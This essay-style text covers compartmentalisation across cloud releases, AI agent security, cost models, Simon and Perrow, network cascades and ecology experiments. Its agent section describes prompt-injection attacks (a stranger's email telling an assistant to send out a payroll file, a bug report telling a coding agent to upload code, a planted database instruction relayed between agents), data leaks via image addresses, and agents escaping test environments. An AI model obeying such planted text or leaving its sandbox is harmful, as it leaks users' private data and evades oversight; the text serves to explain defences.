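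Distance between sites also matters, because copies in neighbouring zones, or even neighbouring countries, offer limited protection in a war. Haranas reports that drone strikes damaged several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and that customers had to move their work to other sites.

### Releasing changes one cell at a time

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad change by installing it in one cell and watching the results before moving to the next. With ten cells and an hour between them, a fault that appears within the hour affects 10% of customers, but one that takes five hours to appear will already be in half the cells.

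The last cell receives the change nine hours after the first. That delay hardly matters for a new feature, but it leaves some customers exposed for longer if the change repairs a security flaw. Engineers could finish in two hours by installing it in one cell, then three, then the other six, but a fault that takes 90 minutes to appear would then affect four cells instead of two. During any staged release, engineers must also run two versions at once, and they need tools to monitor and repair every cell separately.

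Google's outage shows that installing new code in stages is not enough if the code does not run during those stages. Google could have used a *feature flag*, a switch that turns on new code in one place at a time, and tested the code with a policy that made it run. It could also have sent the policy data to one region first.

Cloudflare had good reason to send its file everywhere fast, because attackers change their methods quickly. But the faulty file crashed the program as soon as a machine loaded it, so a one-minute trial on a few machines would probably have caught the fault. That delay would have mattered little for a file that Cloudflare replaced every five minutes. Machines could also have kept the previous file when the new one was too large. Cloudflare has promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks data from customers, and to add switches that turn off a feature worldwide.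 Those switches would speed up repairs, but a mistake in using one would also take effect worldwide.

When a change cannot wait for a trial, limiting its speed can help. In February 2026 a Cloudflare clean-up program misread an empty value as an instruction to remove every block of internet addresses that customers had brought to its network. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before engineers stopped it. A limit of 1% an hour would have kept the first hour's loss to about 44 blocks. AWS is adding a similar limit to its load balancers, so that failed health checks cannot remove too much capacity at once. The limit must still let the system remove machines that really are faulty.

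## AI agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as an email account or a file store. Agents often read web pages and messages from strangers, who can include instructions for the agent to follow. Developers limit the harm by restricting what the agent can reach, or by having one model read the untrusted text and another choose the actions. Both approaches prevent the agent from doing some useful tasks.

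### Instructions and data in one stream

The program that runs an agent sends the model the developer's rules, the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, for example to open the latest email. Ordinary software makes the call and adds the email to the text, and the model reads all of the text again to choose its next step. The rules, the request and an email that a stranger may have written are now in one sequence, with no boundary between them.

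Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into this sequence. Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects something else, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname to the database separately. Language models have no reliable equivalent. A developer can label the email as untrusted, but the label is only more text for the model to interpret, unlike the base and bound, which a processor enforces.

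Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in security. An attacker can keep rewording the email until one version gets through.

Newer models resist simple attacks much better than older ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) reports 949 attack tests on each of five models. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of tests on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers note that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model tested. Results also depend on the benchmark. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), 1.9% of attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded on an older benchmark and 9.0% on a newer one.

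### An assistant with an inbox, private files and a way to send

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data from an agent that reads untrusted input, has access to private data and can send data out. Suppose an assistant reads an accountant's inbox, searches her files and sends email for her. She asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One, from a stranger, contains an instruction to find the payroll file and send it to an outside address. If the model follows it, ordinary file permissions do not stop the theft, because the accountant has allowed the assistant to search her files and send email. The assistant is then a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

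Removing any one of the three closes this path.

| Removed | Why the file does not leak | Task lost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The stranger's instruction never reaches the assistant | Summarising or answering incoming email |
| Private data | The assistant has nothing secret to send | Answering from her files or earlier messages |
| Outward channel | The assistant may find the file but cannot pass it on | Sending replies without her help |

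Removing an agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted text, or its ability to send data out is harder than it looks. An inbox is both private and untrusted, so an email assistant without access to private data could see only the message in front of it. An assistant can also send data out without sending email. If it displays a picture from a web address, the request for the picture can carry private data in the address.

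Preventing leaks does not prevent other kinds of harm. An assistant with no private data could still send the accountant's colleagues a false request in her name, and one that cannot send anything out could still delete an urgent message.

Instead of removing the outward channel, the developer could have the accountant approve each message. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider this fairly easy on a desktop computer but much more burdensome through a voice interface. Even a careful user could miss private data hidden in invisible characters, and people who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

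### File and network limits for coding agents

A coding agent writes and runs programs, often on a developer's own machine. It reads untrusted text whenever it opens a stranger's bug report. Willison quotes an example from OpenAI's documentation in which a bug report contains an instruction to run a command that would send the developer's latest code to an outside website.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which its coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands under two limits. The agent can change files only in its working folder. Its network traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that restricts which internet domains the agent can reach and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic warns that neither limit is enough alone. Without the network limit, a compromised agent could send out the developer's login keys. Without the file limit, it could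 alter system files to gain network access.

OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, runs with network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The cloud version can use the network during setup to install the software a task needs, before the agent starts work. Turning the network off removes the outward channel, but the agent then cannot download a library it later needs. As a compromise, OpenAI's policy for its own staff allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to *Running Codex safely*.

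These sandboxes can also save the user time, because the agent needs no approval for routine commands inside them. But Anthropic's statement that sandboxing leaves even a successful injection "fully isolated" is too strong. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that the sandbox for individual commands does not cover some parts of a session, such as built-in tools and connections to outside services. To isolate the whole session, users must run the entire program in a sandbox or container. Data can also be stolen through an approved website if the site accepts uploads from anyone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had left test environments and reached outside systems.

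A sandbox also allows permitted actions that the user did not want. If the accountant's assistant may send email, a limit on network destinations that allows her reply to a client will also allow a message that contains the payroll.

### Separating the reader from the planner

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to become reliably safe with current language models. They propose that untrusted text should be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. Their six design patterns enforce this restriction to different degrees.

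| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that document |
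| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another with no tools reads; the planner never sees the reader's answers | Falsify an answer |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the readers | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

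Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar invitation can still change what the email says, but it cannot make the assistant send another one.

The researchers expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because its choice of actions seldom needs to depend on what a message says. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because a planner that cannot see the results of one query cannot decide whether it needs another.

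### How CaMeL handles a false address

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which combines a separate planner and reader with checks on where data goes. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with a request to send Bob a document. Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes that an attacker may have altered.

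1. The planner sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. The reader, which has no tools, extracts the address from the notes. If the attacker has changed the notes, this may be the attacker's address.
3. A special interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, so the address carries a record that it came from the notes.
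4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter applies a policy, for example that documents may go only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, it can block the email or ask the user.

The dual LLM pattern alone would have sent the document to the attacker, because the planned actions were correct and only the address was false. CaMeL uses the term "capabilities" for labels that record where data came from and who may read it, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to a file.

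CaMeL's developers acknowledge that writing and updating these policies is a burden, and that users may tire of approving requests. Willison is wary of any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues compared CaMeL's published result for GPT-4o with their own run of an undefended agent. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policy checks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a newer defence, also called SecureClaw.

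| Test | Tasks completed in the comparison | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, GPT-4o | 83.0% with no defence | 53.6% |
| Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% with CaMeL's policy checks off | 37.5% with them on |
| All tasks, 2026 rerun | 60.8% with SecureClaw | 29.9% |

No attack succeeded in the first or third test of CaMeL, or in the completed banking runs with the policies on. The results vary with the model and the policies, so they do not give a single general figure for CaMeL's overhead.

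The banking tests help to explain why some legitimate tasks fail. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop the attack. The policies matter mainly for the other 47, but they also block legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill from details in a file, because the payment then depends on untrusted data.

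CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. In a separate test on multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but a drop of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These two also had the least to gain from CaMeL on the attack benchmark, because they resisted nearly every attack without it.

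A filter can score better than CaMeL on such benchmarks, but it offers no guarantee, because an attacker can try to fool the filter too. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a second model to remove suspicious instructions from tool outputs. Their agent completed 74.1% of the AgentDojo tasks, and no attack succeeded. However, they concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, and built stronger ones that adapt to the defence. CaMeL is easier to justify where one leak would be very harmful and the tasks are predictable enough to plan in advance.

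### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan. With suitable policies, it also limits where labelled data can go. It assumes that the user's request is safe, so it does not help if a user pastes in an attacker's text. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL also does not check what the agent tells the user. A malicious document could still produce a false summary that persuades the user to do something harmful.

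Information can also leak through the pattern of permitted actions. If a program fetches a web page once for every £1,000 in an account, the page's owner can estimate the balance by counting the requests, even though no request contains it. Garby and colleagues also found errors in CaMeL's tracking. For example, when the interpreter inserted an untrusted value into longer text, it began to treat the value as trusted.

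### The 2026 successors

Several agents that each run CaMeL may not be safe together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated two others. The coordinator asked the first for job applicants' details from a database, summarised them and asked the second to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator's program put the summary into its message to the second agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request, so the agent also emailed the details to an outside address.

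The proposed remedy gives each message two parts, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across the five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the remedy.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Suppose a policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step. CaMeLoT detects it in advance and returns the program to the planner for correction, although it may also reject some safe plans because it handles loops in a simplified way.

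Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to plan for, because the planner cannot see what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches for likely situations, an average of about 40 per plan. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude agent had completed, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. An attacker could not add actions but could influence which branch the agent took, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent would click under its plan.

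Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents and proved by computer that it tracks information correctly. Before reading any outside data, their agent's planner can allow a particular action to use it. Using GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on. Across three models, it stopped all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels that record where data came from could not distinguish the false bill from the real one, because both came from the same file.

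## How far to divide: models of cost, coupling and loss

Each extra compartment reduces the share of a system that one breach can destroy, but it costs money and can slow the work. A simple formula gives the number of compartments with the lowest total cost. That number changes if one large loss would be fatal, if the boundaries leak, or if too much has to pass between compartments. Herbert Simon's theory of nearly decomposable systems can help designers decide where to put the boundaries. Network researchers have modelled how failures spread between connected systems, and ecologists have run experiments on living populations in divided habitats.

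### The cheapest number of compartments

Suppose that a company has a system worth L, and that a breach occurs in any year with probability p. The company divides the system into n equal compartments, and a breach destroys only one. If each compartment costs c a year, then

total yearly cost = cn + pL/n

The cost of the compartments rises with n, and the expected loss falls. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

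n = √(pL/c)

If p is 2%, L is £50 million and c is £10,000, the best number of compartments is √100, or 10. The company then pays £100,000 a year for compartments and loses an average of £100,000 a year to breaches, a total of £200,000. An undivided system would cost it £1.01 million a year.

The tenth compartment reduces the expected loss by about £11,100, which is more than it costs. An eleventh would reduce it by only £9,100. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains Gordon and Loeb's broader model of security spending, which follows the same rule of spending until an extra pound reduces the expected loss by only a pound.

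The company can misjudge the number of compartments quite badly without much harm. Either five or twenty compartments would bring the total to £250,000, a quarter above the minimum. Because the best number of compartments rises with the square root of p, a company that overestimated p by a factor of four would build only twice as many as it needed.

### Fatal losses, leaks and delays

| Change to the example | Best number | Yearly cost |
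|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | £200,000 |
| A single loss above £4 million bankrupts the company | 13 | £207,000 |
| Each breach has a 5% chance of destroying everything | 10 | £245,000 |
| Every pair of compartments costs £2,000 a year in delays | 7 | £255,000 |

Suppose the company cannot survive losing more than £4 million at once. With ten compartments, each breach destroys £5 million, so the company would have a 33% chance of bankruptcy over twenty years. Three more compartments would remove that risk for about £7,000 a year. If the company could survive losing no more than £1 million, it would need 50 compartments, at a total cost of £520,000 a year. Choosing 50 compartments over ten would be worthwhile if bankruptcy cost more than £16 million on top of the direct loss.

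If each breach has a chance q of opening every boundary, the total becomes

cn + pL × (q + (1 − q)/n)

With q at 5%, the best number of compartments is still ten, but the company loses at least £50,000 a year on average however many it builds. It would do better to improve the boundaries than to add compartments, because halving q would save £22,500 a year, while an eleventh compartment would cost more than it saved.

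Delays matter more as compartments multiply, because going from ten compartments to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Division slows some systems far more than others. Chrome's separate processes barely delayed most pages, whereas a fixed bulkhead across a ferry's vehicle deck would stop vehicles from driving through. The slowdown depends on how much has to cross each boundary, and therefore on where the designer puts it.

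### Boundaries where interaction is weakest

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room soon even out, but the rooms take much longer to match one another.

Suppose that half the temperature difference between cubicles in a room disappears every hour, and half the difference between rooms every two days. After six hours, the cubicles differ by less than 2% of their original difference, while the rooms still differ by 92% of theirs. Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, but in the long run it responds to their average temperature, though not to the temperatures of their individual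 cubicles.

Simon was describing systems, not instructing designers, but his description implies that a boundary causes least disruption where little needs to cross it. Suppose that programs A and B exchange 1,000 messages a day, as do C and D, and that every other pair exchanges ten. If a boundary separates A and B from C and D, 40 messages a day have to cross it. If it separates A and C from B and D, 2,020 have to cross, which is about fifty times as much traffic to check for the same number of compartments.

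Physical distance can be a poor guide to interaction. Simon pointed out that nerve cells and telephone wires let distant parts interact strongly, and in Poland a private mobile network connected a heating plant to a wind farm. *Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems* (Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha, 2015) proposes finding compartments by looking for groups within which a disturbance spreads quickly but between which it spreads slowly.

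Simon also used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why stable parts are useful. Each builds watches of 1,000 pieces, and the telephone interrupts them once in every 100 pieces on average. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart at each interruption. Hora builds stable groups of ten pieces, then joins ten groups at a time, so he loses only the group he is working on. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact count of the expected steps gives a factor of about 2,000, which is still large enough to put Tempus out of business.

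Some systems are harder to divide. Simon noted that consumers are strongly linked to most other parts of an economy, much as one password server may be linked to every part of a company. Causes may also be non-linear, according to *Simon on complexity* (2013), so that a small change has a disproportionate effect. For example, a slight rise in voltage can disconnect a whole power plant. Even in Simon's building, the walls only delay the spread of heat. Such a boundary is useful if somebody can repair the damage in the meantime.

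### Perrow's objection to added safeguards

An added safeguard helped to cause the accident at the Fermi reactor, and Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999) cites Chernobyl as another case, where tests of a new safety system contributed to the meltdown. The book also cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that engineers added spare components to prevent common-cause failures but caused more of them by making the plant more complex.

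Perrow also used the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis to show how parts can interact unexpectedly. Near New Orleans, a submerged wreck cut open the hull where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat made it flow faster. It then leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The fire spread through a fire door that somebody had tied open. Later, firefighters opened another door and a series of explosions followed. They blamed oil vapour and gave up on that part of the ship, but the cause was three small gas tanks stored inside the door.

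The tanker fire is weak evidence against dividing a ship, since it would probably have spread more easily without bulkheads. But it shows that a shaft seal can connect compartments that the crew think are separate.

The company example can show how much Perrow's objection matters. Suppose each compartment's boundary equipment has a chance k each year of causing an accident that destroys the whole system. The cost of a compartment then rises from c to c + kL. If k is one in 100,000, this adds only £500, and ten compartments is still best. If k is one in 1,000, it adds £50,000, and the best number falls to four. A plain steel wall probably has a very low k, but automatic equipment may have a higher one. In 2025, for example, AWS's health checks removed healthy capacity.

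The researchers who cited air traffic control as a safe but tightly coupled system said the same of aircraft carriers. Dulac and colleagues reject both examples, the second because a carrier in peacetime can usually delay or divert aircraft. They also offer their own reply to Perrow, that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. They add that designers often choose tight coupling for efficiency or extra functions, and that a simpler, decoupled design can usually achieve the same basic goals.

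Perrow largely agreed about decoupling. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) recommended dividing systems into units joined by monitored links, even though this reduces efficiency. He wanted safety measures designed in from the start, because those added later cause a disproportionate share of accidents. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) credited Simon with the distinction between integrated and modular systems. He still held that society should abandon dangerous systems that cannot be divided, and he counted existing nuclear plants among them.

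The same essay gives an example from the nineteenth-century textile industry. New England's huge, integrated mills were efficient and very profitable but vulnerable to fires, floods and downturns. The industry around Philadelphia was the same size but consisted of small firms, and workers whose firm failed moved to another nearby. This division protected Philadelphia from the failure of single firms, but not from foreign competition and cheaper labour in the South, which affected all the firms. Both regions' industries declined under these pressures from the end of the century.

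### Collapse in networks that depend on each other

Compartments can also fail together because each needs something from another. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks of randomly connected nodes, which might represent power stations and the computers that control them. Each node depends on one node in the other network. A node works only while it belongs to its own network's giant component, the one connected group that contains a large share of the nodes.

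The researchers remove some nodes at random, together with their partners. Other nodes lose their connection to the giant component and fail, and so do their partners in the other network. Those failures cut off more nodes, and the process repeats until nothing more fails. If a fraction p of the nodes survives the first removal and nodes have k links on average, the share P that still works at the end satisfies

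one network: P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))

two interdependent networks: P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the working group. It is squared for two networks because a node and its partner must both have one. With four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, each of two interdependent networks |
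|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0 |
| 70% | 9% | 0 |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears when 75% of its nodes have been removed. The interdependent networks collapse when 38.6% have been removed, while almost a third of their nodes are still working. An operator who watched only the share of working nodes might have little warning of the collapse.

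Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few highly connected nodes, or hubs, make a single network more robust to random failures but make interdependent networks more fragile. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails.

The review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) uses the 2003 Italian blackout as an example of such feedback, because power and communications failures made each other worse. But the model exaggerates the dependence in most real systems. *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010) calls the model's assumptions about coupling "somewhat unrealistic" and its failure mechanism very specific. *Robustness of One-to-Many Interdependent Higher-order Networks Against Cascading Failures* (2025) also considers strict dependence unrealistic and lets only some nodes depend on the other network.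 As the share of dependent nodes rises, failures passing between the networks come to matter more than failures spreading within each one. The Polish wind farms, which kept generating without remote control, were an example of weak dependence.

Researchers have reproduced the abrupt collapse in a laboratory. *Multilayer network science* (2025) describes an experiment with connected layers of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. The experiment confirmed that the mechanism can occur in a physical system, but not that power grids or companies behave the same way.

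Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, simulated these networks with a model calibrated to experiments. When a segment stops superconducting, it heats its neighbours and pushes current into them, which may make them fail too. As the researchers increased the distance the heat travelled, the transition changed from gradual to one that started in a small area and spread, and then to an abrupt change across the whole network. The abstract models have the same three stages.

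But long-range coupling could also make the simulated material more stable as it warmed, whereas in the abstract models it usually does harm. In those models, a dependency has the same strength at any distance. In the material, heat that spreads farther has less effect at each point, and the segments can recover when they cool. A model with permanent, equally strong dependencies may therefore overstate the danger in systems whose links weaken with distance or whose parts can recover.

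### Links that carry away excess load

In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, a link between networks is a dependency. A link can also let one network pass excess load to another, much as connected grids share reserves. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht studied such links with a "sandpile" model in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011; journal version 2012).

The researchers dropped grains of sand, representing load, onto random nodes. When a node had as many grains as links, it toppled and sent one grain along each link, which could make its neighbours topple too. About 1% of the grains disappeared as they moved, so the network did not fill up. The main simulation used two million grains and two networks of 2,000 nodes, with three internal links per node. A varying share of the nodes also had a link to the other network.

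In a model of two linked networks, the chance that a cascade toppled more than half of a given network fell by 70% as the share of nodes linked to the other network rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%. The chance fell because the other network usually absorbed the extra load. Beyond 7.5% it rose again, because load sent to the other network returned more easily and cascades that began there spread across more often.

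No single amount of connection was best for every purpose:

- Isolation minimised small cascades but made the largest ones more likely.
- The largest cascades across both networks together grew as the researchers added links, mainly because each new link let the system hold more load. When they turned internal links into external ones instead, these cascades did not grow significantly.
- If one network had three internal links per node and the other four, the best share of connected nodes was about 5% for the first and 30% for the second, so their owners would disagree about how many links to build.

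Brummitt and colleagues also used the layouts of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. In one of the grids, the largest cascades became smaller as the number of links rose from none to eight and then to 16. But sand does not follow the laws that govern electric current, and it does not flow from generators to customers. The researchers acknowledge this but note that the model resembles some that engineers use for blackouts. The model also has no equivalent of the rising voltage that brought down the Iberian grid. The 7.5% figure is therefore not a target for grid planners, although the model gives a plausible reason why both isolation and heavy interconnection can be dangerous.

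### Modules in simulations and living populations

Kfir-Cohen, Ben Porath and colleagues (2026), in *Two phase transitions in modular multiplex networks*, modelled dependence and compartments together. They simulated 100 million nodes in 10,000 modules, which might represent cities. Every node had two sets of links, such as power and communications, and needed both to work. Nodes had an average of four links of each kind within their module, but each module had only about ten links of each kind to other modules.

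The network failed in two stages. By the researchers' formula, modules linked only to their four neighbours separate once about 29% of the nodes are gone. Each then keeps working alone until about 39% are gone, the same threshold as for two interdependent networks without modules. Between these two thresholds, the modules limit the damage to a loss of contact with each other, but they do not prevent the final collapse.

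The modules separate gradually if links join only neighbouring modules, and abruptly if links can join modules at any distance. Real cities are less uniform than these modules, and engineers can strengthen the most important links instead of leaving failures to chance.

Ecologists have tested whether modules limit the spread of damage through animal populations. In *Networks on the workbench*, Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues (2014) kept hundreds of springtails, tiny soil animals, in networks of patches grouped into modules, with many links within each module and few between them. They removed most of the animals from one patch and used image recognition to count those in the others. Patches in the same module as the damaged patch had smaller populations than patches the same number of steps away in other modules, so the module boundaries had limited the effect.

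At first the team found that modular networks supported as many animals as other networks. But in the mathematical model in their 2017 paper, more modular networks had smaller total populations when there was no disturbance. With even a small local disturbance, the protection from modularity outweighed this loss. The trade-off is the same as in the company example, where compartments cost money every year and save it only after a breach.

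The effect also occurs outdoors. In *Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks*, Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues (2025) disturbed one module in networks of seaweed patches, and invading algae spread mainly to other patches in the same module. But living populations, unlike burned cables or sunken ships, can regrow and send out new colonists, so we can infer little from these experiments about how long a machine would take to recover.

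Links can also help a population survive. *Habitat connectivity buffers extinction under extreme droughts in experimental metapopulations* reports an experiment in which links between patches protected the same species of springtail against extinction during drought. Links let animals move to patches where others have died out. A manager of nature reserves therefore has to consider whether the more likely danger is one that spreads along the links, such as an invading species, or one that strikes many patches at once and leaves survivors that need links to return to the empty patches.
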